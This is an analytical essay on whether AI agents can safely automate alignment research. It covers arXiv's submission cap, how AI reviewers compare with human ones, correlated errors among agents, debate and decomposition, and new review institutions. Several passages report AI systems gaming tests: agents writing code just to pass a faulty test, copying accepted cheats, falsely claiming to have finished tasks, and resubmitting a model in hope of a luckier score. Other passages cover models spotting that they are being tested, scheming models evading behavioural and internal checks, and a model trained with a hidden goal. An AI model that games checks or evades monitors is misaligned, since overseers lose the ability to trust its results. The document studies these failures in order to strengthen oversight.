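The best methods reduced each of the ten failures. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which Chen and colleagues had collected human proposals, the agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced alignment researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

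The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods had chance variation in their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. The unseen benchmarks are better evidence, because luck on the first set would not carry over to them.

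The improvements may also have come with some loss of general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, that scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. They rejected methods that damaged general abilities, but counted a drop as damage only if it was too large to be sampling error, which meant more than about 11 to 13 points with tests of this size.

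Both teams chose problems with a numerical score. Wen and colleagues call theirs "outcome-gradable" and note that most alignment research is not. Chen and colleagues cite the warning by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues that automation is dangerous where flawed human judgment lets an agent's errors pass. In their own study, Chen and colleagues used benchmarks fixed in advance to decide whether a method worked. This makes the results easier to believe but leaves out the judgment that alignment research most needs. A deception benchmark is only a proxy, and agents cannot improve a score for a kind of failure that nobody has thought to measure.

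Anthropic has tried using one Claude model to align another that is slightly more capable. Chen and colleagues describe an early experiment in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

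### arXiv's limit on submissions

People who screen papers have noticed that researchers outside the AI companies use these tools too. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

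Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, attributes the surge mainly to AI tools, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site known in English as The Paper. But the totals do not show how many papers AI wrote. Some authors use it only to speed up papers they would have written anyway, and the number of people working on AI has also grown.

Boboris explains that before AI, people could only write papers so fast, and volunteer moderators restricted the few who far exceeded that pace. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed nobody to submit more than two papers a month, in any subject. 闻乐 adds that a rejected paper counts towards the two because moderators have already spent time on it. arXiv complained in particular about thin papers and "salami" papers, which split one study into several papers.

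The rule should discourage some of this. An author who can submit only two papers a month has a reason to combine sliced-up results into one paper, and to hold back weak work, since each rejection uses up half the month's allowance. Bergstrom and Gross's model of journals relies on the same kind of self-screening. At two a month, an author using a system like FARS would need more than four years to submit its 100 papers.

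But the cap limits papers per person, so about 20,000 people submitting two each would match September's total. It also delays a researcher who has three good papers ready. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Like ICLR's new limit for authors who cannot review, the cap is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a paper is good.

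### How closely AI reviewers match human ones

AI reviewers might be able to read all the new papers if people cannot. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) tested some AI reviewers on AI-written papers. They took eight award-winning machine-learning papers from 2025, reduced each to a description of its hypotheses and planned experiments, and gave the descriptions to six automated research systems. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. Three AI reviewers assessed the remaining 37, and ten were accepted.

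Human experts then reviewed those ten papers and mostly thought they should have been rejected. In 59% of their evaluations, they found fabricated or unsupported claims in the paper. More computing did not reliably produce better papers. The cheapest system did better with the human reviewers than the most expensive one, which had processed 38 times as much text.

The AI and human reviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of only 0.29, but their soundness ratings had a correlation of 0.77. In the 1981 study of grant proposals, the correlations between two sets of human reviewers were 0.60 to 0.66. Correlation measures how similarly reviewers rank papers, not how lenient they are. If an AI reviewer gave every paper two points more than a person did, their ratings would correlate perfectly, but the AI would still accept far too many papers.

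These figures come from about ten papers, so the true correlation for overall ratings could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Human reviewers read only the papers the AI reviewers had accepted, so the study cannot show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The research systems mostly ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were old models by 2026, so newer systems may write better papers.

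In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the narrower task of reviewing programs, some of which cheated on a test. The model approved only one of 172 cheats. The two results are compatible because whether a program breaks a stated rule is a more clear-cut question than whether a paper deserves publication. AI reviewers may soon relieve people of much of the work of checking rules while remaining unreliable at judging papers.

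### Why reviewers might miss an agent's errors

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents and people study how to align the next, more capable model. Together they produce an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. A mistaken assessment at any stage could therefore affect all later ones. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, and argue that the plan could still fail through honest mistakes.

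The first premise is that a safety assessment depends on tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging how relevant each proxy is and how to combine many results. Even work that seems clear-cut involves judgment. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous reply. People are often bad at such judgments too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give up the idea.

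The second premise is that training removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't, because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 500 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 500 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 450 errors and miss 550. If training removes 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 100 obvious and 450 subtle errors remain. Reviewers who catch errors at the same rates will then catch 125 and miss 425.

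The agent has improved, but the number of errors that reviewers find has fallen by 72%, while the number they miss has fallen by only 23%. Anyone who judges the agent by the errors reviewers find will greatly overestimate its improvement.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file's name, it can detect that it is being tested. A reviewer who checks the statistics carefully could easily overlook this. Models can also sometimes identify who wrote a text from clues too subtle for people to notice, so a model might recognize a test even if its files had harmless names.

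The volume of research makes all this worse because hurried reviewers miss more errors. Agents may eventually design the measures of alignment as well as try to improve scores on them. A flaw in one measure would then affect every study that used it.

Some safety arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Mathematicians can accept a proof before they understand it if a proof checker such as Lean has verified it. But an argument that a model is safe would probably rest partly on judgments about evidence, and proof checkers can't verify those judgments.

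The last premise is that agents' errors are likely to coincide. Copies of one model have the same training and internal settings, so they may all overlook the same thing. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy relied on one basic technique, and 95% of those against power-seeking relied on another. The agents read the same survey of earlier research and one another's results, which could explain the similarity even if they were not copies of one model. But Claude models also approved the code, audited the finished models and searched for cheating, so a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected all these checks.

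### Ten studies and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of what drives its behaviour. To illustrate how much the shared assumption matters, suppose the odds that the model is safe are 4 to 1 before anyone studies it. A safe model would pass every study, and an unsafe one has a one-in-three chance of passing each, so passing a study triples the odds that the model is safe.

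If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The odds rise to about 236,000 to 1, and most people would deploy the model.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case an unsafe model would pass all ten studies. The chance that an unsafe model passes them all is 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1, or just over 0.1. A safe model is certain to pass, so ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by just under ten, to about 40 to 1. That leaves about a 1 in 41 chance that the model is unsafe, instead of 1 in 236,000.

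| Studies passed | Odds of safety if the studies are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 36 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 4 | 324 to 1 | 36 to 1 |
| 10 | 236,196 to 1 | 40 to 1 |
| 20 | about 14 billion to 1 | 40 to 1 |

Ten studies with a shared assumption therefore provide little more evidence than two independent ones, and the next ten add almost nothing. Agents that can produce a study every few hours would add many more such studies without much raising the odds that the model is safe. One more study of the same strength that did not rely on the assumption would raise those odds from 40:1 to 120:1. Testing the assumption itself could help even more. If a test cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the odds would be about 400:1.

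The final odds depend almost entirely on the 10%, which someone has to estimate by judgment. At 30%, the odds would be only about 13 to 1. The ten studies don't help estimate it, because they would look the same whether the assumption was true or an unsafe model was exploiting its failure.

Shared flaws can also be hard to find. Checking the papers two at a time is not enough, because three results can depend on one another even if every pair is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, consider how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts gives no information about either of the others, but knowing two determines the third. Reviewers could make the task manageable by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but they would then have to trust its judgment of which papers matter.

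### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work together can also pick up one another's bad habits. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them using GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which required an incorrect answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed this test, or stop and report the problem. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

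Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, each with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A third of the agents in teams cheated even when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which stated that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests.

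An automated research community would have a similar record in its published papers. Like human researchers, agents would read them to learn both what is true and what kind of work gets accepted.

Some agents copied cheats that had already been caught. The AI reviewer approved only one cheat in 172, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then read them cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no program could pass without cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would work better.

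Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 after one honest teammate posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because agents on a problem that makes cheating easy would cheat more often and also have more cheating neighbours. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved to a second problem.

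Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't settle which company's models are safer. In a further experiment, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

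All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Researchers also seldom face a test that honest work is certain to fail, though some face a test close to that. A scientist whose experiment finds no effect may be unable to publish it in a journal that wants positive results, and can see from the journal's other papers that some people do find effects.

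### Caught errors and real ability

Bowkis and colleagues concede that many of the errors agents make today are fairly easy to catch. They cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task 29% of the time. So agents make serious errors, but people can find them. Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One of them called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its problem.

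Comparing the cheats found by two monitors gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one finds 40 cheats, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's cheats, so if they search independently, it probably found about 60% of all cheats. That puts the total at about 50. Together the monitors found 46, so they missed about four. But if both overlook the same kind of cheat, the estimate is too low, and comparing their lists will not reveal the error. Chen and colleagues used a Claude model to confirm suspected cheating by other copies of the same model, so their 2.4% could be too low for this reason.

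Another reply is that people in a field share biases too, as psychologists shared poor statistical habits before the replication crisis. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and list human reviewers' biases among the sources of correlated error. Their argument depends on agents' errors overlapping more than people's do. They give reasons to expect this but no measurements. Human researchers at least have different teachers, employers and rivals, who sometimes notice what a whole laboratory has missed.

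Some of the similarity between agents may also be avoidable. Wen and colleagues' agents soon converged on a few approaches when left to choose for themselves, but giving each agent a different starting point prevented this and led to better results. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more unusual methods, those methods scored as well or better. The new method for power-seeking also did much better in a separate audit, although the one for sycophancy did worse. Variety of this kind reduces the risk that every study relies on the same method, but it doesn't help if the agents all misjudge what the results mean in the same way.

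The best reply is that AI has done very well on hard problems whose answers people can check, and at least some of that ability should carry over to work that is harder to check. AI has proved famous conjectures, and its alignment methods have beaten those of experienced researchers on the same benchmarks. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which suggests that agents already choose reasonable starting ideas.

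However, the agents had a score to guide them. An agent that tries 150 methods and keeps the best one can succeed with only moderate judgment, because the benchmark score shows which one is best. Writing is often offered as proof that models can also learn fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can train a model to write well because most people can tell when a piece of writing is good. People are bad at judging whether ten studies share a hidden flaw, so they cannot train a model to do that in the same way. Wen and colleagues could measure that their method gained only half a point on a production model, so they learned that it had not carried over. A company that wrongly concluded from studies that shared a flaw that its next model was safe might have no measurement to reveal the mistake before release.

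## Ways to keep judgment reliable, and the evidence for them

A company can reduce the risk of such a mistake by relying less on judgment. It can split a large question into smaller ones that people can check, or prove theorems about parts of it. For example, there is no accepted test for whether a model is safe to release, but a team can plant 200 attacks in the model's work and count how many the company's monitor catches.

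### Splitting the question and proving theorems

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) propose that researchers who work with AI keep a map of each project. The map has separate symbols for questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, and arrows that show which items depend on which. It also records whether a person or an AI system introduced each item, and who has checked it. If someone revises an assumption, everyone can see which claims to recheck.

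Such a map would show that the ten safety studies share one assumption, because ten arrows would lead from the symbol for that assumption. It would also show where claims support one another in a circle, which adds no independent evidence for any of them. Celik and Al-Hashimi have not tested the idea, and the map can contain only the assumptions that somebody has noticed.

Somebody also has to judge whether the separate claims, taken together, are enough to support the conclusion. If a safety argument needs five claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%. But the argument can be much less reliable than that if it also needs a sixth claim that nobody wrote down.

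Proving a theorem at least requires researchers to state some of their assumptions exactly. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, lists *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* as under review. The paper is about a user who lets a panel of possibly misaligned AI reviewers approve another agent's actions. Each reviewer reports whether an action would be an improvement by the reviewer's own values.

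Suppose the user cares equally about safety and speed. The first reviewer scores an action as twice the gain in safety minus the gain in speed, and the second scores it as twice the gain in speed minus the gain in safety. The first reviewer would approve an action that gains one unit of safety and loses five of speed, which would leave the user worse off. But the two scores always add up to the gain in safety plus the gain in speed, which is the user's total benefit, so any action that both reviewers score above zero benefits the user. The paper proves a general version of this result. In its experiments with existing models, panels could protect the user even when no single reviewer was aligned.

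The hard part is now judging what the reviewers value. If the user also cares about privacy and neither reviewer does, both could approve an action that publishes everyone's records. Lean could check the proof, but not whether a real panel meets the condition. Developers at least learn to look for a panel whose members, between them, care about everything the user cares about.

### Judging the producer as well as the product

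When people can't fully check a piece of research, they can consider who or what produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls this process-focused evaluation and contrasts it with output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself. For example, a reader can assess a string theory textbook by following its arguments (output-focused), or by looking into the reputations of the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it (process-focused).

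Most people judge work or a claim both by examining it and by considering who produced it. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a brilliant liar. A manager's checks may catch an employee's honest mistakes in a program but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose, so those checks are good enough only if the manager has some other reason to think the employee is honest.

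Carlsmith expects that checking the work itself will not always be enough, even with plenty of AI help. He doubts that a giant team of average online workers could assess new work in string theory, even if they divided the job into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the relevant points. Human string theorists might have just as much trouble assessing string theory by a superhuman AI. He considers the immediate task easier, because AI systems would already be very useful if they did alignment research as well as the best human researchers.

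Developers can learn about an AI that does research by studying its behavior on tasks people can check, or by examining its internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do. METR relied on such evidence when it judged Anthropic's models mainly by what they could not do.

In mathematics, Voevodsky was honest, but his faulty lemma survived for years because readers trusted him. A scheming model could pass tests of its behaviour and might also be able to disguise its internal activity. Both kinds of evidence would then fail people who relied on them because they couldn't judge the work itself. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing research is good, and therefore about which human experts an AI system should match.

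### Debate, decomposition and AI reviewers

Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people judge AI work that they could not judge well alone. In one form, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Judges may find it easier to assess a criticism than to think of it. For instance, a reviewer might never notice that a file name reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming, but could confirm it within a minute once a debater pointed it out.

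In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate using questions about texts that the judges had not read. Two language models that had read the text argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and could show the judge quotations that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

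These judges lacked information rather than skill, and a good quotation could supply what they were missing. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried tasks in which the judges could see everything but were weaker models than the debaters. On those tasks, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Someone assessing alignment research is often in the same position as these weaker judges, with all the transcripts but no good way to decide what they mean.

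Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty in 2020. A dishonest debater can present an argument with 100 plausible steps, one of them false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the false step, and a judge who inspects one step at random has a 1% chance of picking it. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may also miss the same flaw, and then neither will point it out to the judge.

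Decomposition divides an assessment into small tasks for different people or AI systems, then combines their answers. It helps when the whole assessment is too long for anyone to check. But suppose 100 agents each estimate one part of a total risk, and each is typically wrong by one unit. If their errors are independent, most cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 10 units. If the agents all err in the same direction, the total is wrong by about 100. Rechecking individual parts may not reveal the problem, since each error is small.

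Checking each part separately can also miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. For example, one agent may confirm that a monitor records everything a model does, and another may confirm that nobody can reach a certain server without the password. Neither is assigned to check whether the password appears in the monitor's records, where the model can read it.

Conference organisers have tried using AI to help review real papers, and the Alignment Journal has summarised their results. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, a scientific society for AI, provided one AI review for each of 22,977 submissions, at less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and one of the biggest leads was in finding technical errors. About 47% of reviewers thought the AI had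 caught problems that people would struggle to notice, 49% thought it had missed problems that people would catch, and 14% changed their assessment because of the AI review.

AAAI's AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, so they helped most where people least needed another person's judgment. The survey measured whether people liked the reviews, not how often the reviews were right.

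For the 2025 ICLR conference, an AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and privately sent the reviewers suggestions for improving them. It looked for vague comments, rude language and criticisms already addressed in the paper. About 27% of the reviewers revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer and fairer, but weaker evidence that it improves the reviewers' decisions.

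Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed in 2025 that authors and reviewers try to convince an AI arbitrator instead of each other. They argue that writing a paper is harder than reviewing it, reviewing is harder than auditing a review, and deciding between two sides that have presented their arguments is easiest. If so, an AI could be a useful arbitrator before it is a good reviewer. Their evidence comes from one paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. Their proposal resembles AI debate, but with people as the debaters, and it fails in the same way if neither side raises the decisive point.

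### Training on tasks that people can check

Another approach is to train AI systems to do research that people can grade, and rely on their good habits carrying over to research that people can't. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds. The first is work measured by a number, such as a benchmark score. The second is normal science, in which experiments and mathematics constrain what people can believe. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, which people judge mostly by thinking about whether the arguments are right. He is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, which include much of alignment research, and wants to use the results to improve the methods for judging the third.

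To test whether a model's good habits carry over to tasks they can't grade, researchers can leave some gradable tasks out of training and use them as stand-ins. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on the hard questions. That is encouraging, but those hard questions had known answers, so the result may not hold for questions that researchers can't grade. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found did not always carry over to new tasks.

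*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* proposes grading agents on how they reach their conclusions, including whether they respond sensibly to evidence and identify the important uncertainties. Graders would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, so that agents could not earn good grades by agreeing with them. The developer would train several agents under slightly different conditions and ask them to debate a question such as whether to release a model. People would need to recognise good steps towards the right answer, but would not need to know the answer themselves.

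An agent that earns good grades may have learned to look for the truth, or to write reasoning that looks good to graders. Grades can't distinguish these habits, because the work they produce differs only where the graders are not competent. According to the proposal itself, AI may be badly sycophantic by default, and the approach depends on developers ruling out serious misalignment first. One commenter added that critics worry less about obviously bad research than about research that is "very subtly bad" and hard to tell from good work.

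A test at level 2 can't settle this if the next step requires a different ability. A model that moves from easy physics to hard physics still has to get the physics right. Judging whether an honesty test measures honesty is a different ability, and people can't grade it well even on easy examples.

Carlsmith points out that commercial pressure may help, because companies also want AI to develop drugs and design products. They can't score every step of that work, so they have good reason to pay for methods that make it trustworthy. But those methods may arrive only after developers have built much more powerful systems. A company can also usually recover more easily from a bad product design than from a mistaken safety assessment.

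### Tests with hidden answers

One way to test judges is to give them questions whose answers someone else already knows. The planted-error studies and the replication markets worked like this, and researchers could do the same with old alignment research. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* suggests training agents without data from after 2020, then checking how many of the main results of 2020 to 2025 they discover. People could take a similar test by assessing old proposals without knowing how they turned out.

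Alignment researchers have already tested auditors by planting a problem for them to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the systems that score a model's replies. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data discovered the goal, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. Four teams are too few to measure a success rate, but because the researchers knew the answer, they could tell when an audit had failed.

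A judge can pass a short test by luck. Someone who answers 30 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 2% chance of getting 21 or more right. If 50 people do this, there is a 66% chance that at least one will score that well and look like an expert. Anyone who uses a short test to choose judges should test the top scorers again on new questions.

Keeping the answers hidden from a model is hard because current models were trained on most published research. Developers would have to train a separate model without the later research, and that model might be less capable than the one they want to assess. A commenter on the proposal added that the model must also be unable to tell whether it is doing original research or work that people know how to grade, and that withholding that much knowledge could make it useless for many kinds of research.

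A more serious limitation is that a test can include only questions that researchers have settled, and those tend to be the easier ones to check. For unsettled questions, a test designer could ask judges which proposals became popular, but this would only measure how well they predict other people's taste, as would the suggested forecasts of MIRI's opinions.

### The Alignment Journal

None of these tests helps much if the reviewers don't read the papers carefully. The organisers of ILIAD, an alignment research conference that about 120 people attended in August 2024, tried to produce a reviewed volume of papers. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) report in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the organisers randomly assigned two reviews to everyone who submitted a paper, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also struggled to keep a consistent standard, and needed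 more than eight months to publish nine papers. They had feared getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

The organisers of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing a public summary. The initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors' replies. This may be because the payments rewarded the reviews and not the discussion that followed, though the conference deadline could also explain the difference.

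The Alignment Journal, which grew out of these trials, plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles that for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived within three weeks. The journal's founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, which they consider reasonable because a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that money could displace people's wish to help, or cause quarrels over which reviews count as excellent, and are prepared to drop the payments if that happens.

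Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss a paper with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, it names the reviewers by default. One reviewer also writes a "reviewer abstract" that explains the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. The reviewer could point out, for example, that a theorem is correct but depends on a doubtful assumption.

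Authors who can't accept the reviewer's abstract may withdraw the paper, which could encourage reviewers to soften their criticism. ODYSSEY had very little conflict of this kind. The payments also slightly favour acceptance, because the proposed $300 bonus is for writing a reviewer abstract, and only accepted papers have one. But a reviewer whose name appears beside a bad paper may regret having recommended it.

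The Alignment Journal's founders let authors and reviewers use AI freely but are cautious in their own use of it. They want it to find errors that an editor can easily confirm before sending a paper out for review, and to suggest reviewers from other fields. They also expect to give reviewers a specialised AI report on each paper, but only after they have submitted their own reviews. This takes longer than showing them the report first, but it keeps their opinions independent of the AI's, so agreement between the two is better evidence.

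MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit a paper. At about that time, the journal's site listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers and had three. It is much too early to know whether the journal's judgments will be better than a conference's. The editors could find out by sending some papers to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did. At $3,000 a paper, a second set of reviews for 30 papers would cost about $90,000.

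Other fields have also had trouble matching reviewers to papers. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) switched from one annual deadline to year-round submissions, partly because assigning all the reviewers at once meant choosing them for availability rather than expertise.

Even a successful Alignment Journal would not review most of the evidence about whether a particular model is safe. According to the journal, a paper's claim should still matter if one ignores the particular model or benchmark used. Editors will reject new benchmarks, and tests of models' abilities or tendencies that come without a theoretical advance. They welcome failed approaches and refutations, which many journals neglect. This is a sensible way to build lasting knowledge, but a company deciding whether to release a model next month will need someone else to judge its tests.

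### Small groups with high entry standards

Wentworth proposed addressing the median researcher problem with a small group of unusually able people, who would not have to persuade a large field to accept a difficult argument. The panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice results shows that a small group can work well, but that panel could rely on a measure of success that all cryptographers accept.

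A small group is also less likely to include someone who would notice a particular mistake. Suppose one researcher in 20 has the background to spot a certain flaw. A group of ten drawn at random has a 60% chance of including nobody who would spot it, compared with 5% for a group of 60. In practice the ten chose one another, probably for similar strengths, so they are even more likely to share a blind spot. A large field may still ignore the people who see the flaw.

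The historical evidence on small groups is mixed. MIRI was early to see the importance of advanced AI but may have planned badly for it, and the Italian geometers accepted one another's faulty proofs. Neither case shows how small groups do on average, because people remember the ones that became famous for success or failure.

Isolation does less damage if a group regularly exposes its work to people who did not choose to join it. The Alignment Journal intends to announce submissions publicly and let anyone volunteer to review them, with editors deciding who is qualified. A group could also publish predictions that outsiders can score. Neither practice requires the group to lower its entry standards, though the journal's editors may still prefer volunteers who think as they do.

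### Limits on output

The last way to match research to the available judgment is to produce or admit less research. arXiv's cap of two submissions a month is the largest current experiment. Submissions had surged before the cap, and September's led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris. A rule in force since 2024 limits each person to three active submissions at any time, as 闻乐 notes, but it did not prevent the surge.

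Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the new cap. That was 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose only about 1%. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown almost 3% a month on average. The cap may therefore have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to show it.

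The rule is also easy to get around. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five colleagues could submit ten joint papers a month. Closing this gap would penalise researchers who contribute to many projects, including some whose work is most valued in their field.

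Celik and Al-Hashimi would limit what people rely on instead of what they produce. They call the checking a result still needs "verification debt". The debt begins when someone uses an unchecked idea to support another claim or a decision, so people can explore speculative ideas without incurring any. If a conclusion rests on ten unchecked results, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. With 20 results, it is about 36%.

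Under their proposal, a project has to stop at "decision gates" before important steps. A named person must then confirm that someone has checked the results the next step depends on, or explicitly accept the remaining debt. For automated alignment research, this seems better than a cap on papers, because agents could explore as much as they liked and reviewers could ignore everything that did not affect a decision. But somebody still has to judge which results matter. A manager with a deadline may also accept debt that should have stopped the project, though there would at least be a record of who accepted it.

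Waiting for reviewers can cause long delays. At six hours of expert time per paper, the 100 papers by FARS would take one reviewer 15 working weeks. Carlsmith worries that AI could greatly speed up work on more capable systems while safety research waits for people, who are slow and scarce. A company that held back only its alignment research would make this worse. To gain time for judgment, it would also have to delay building or releasing the models that the research is about.
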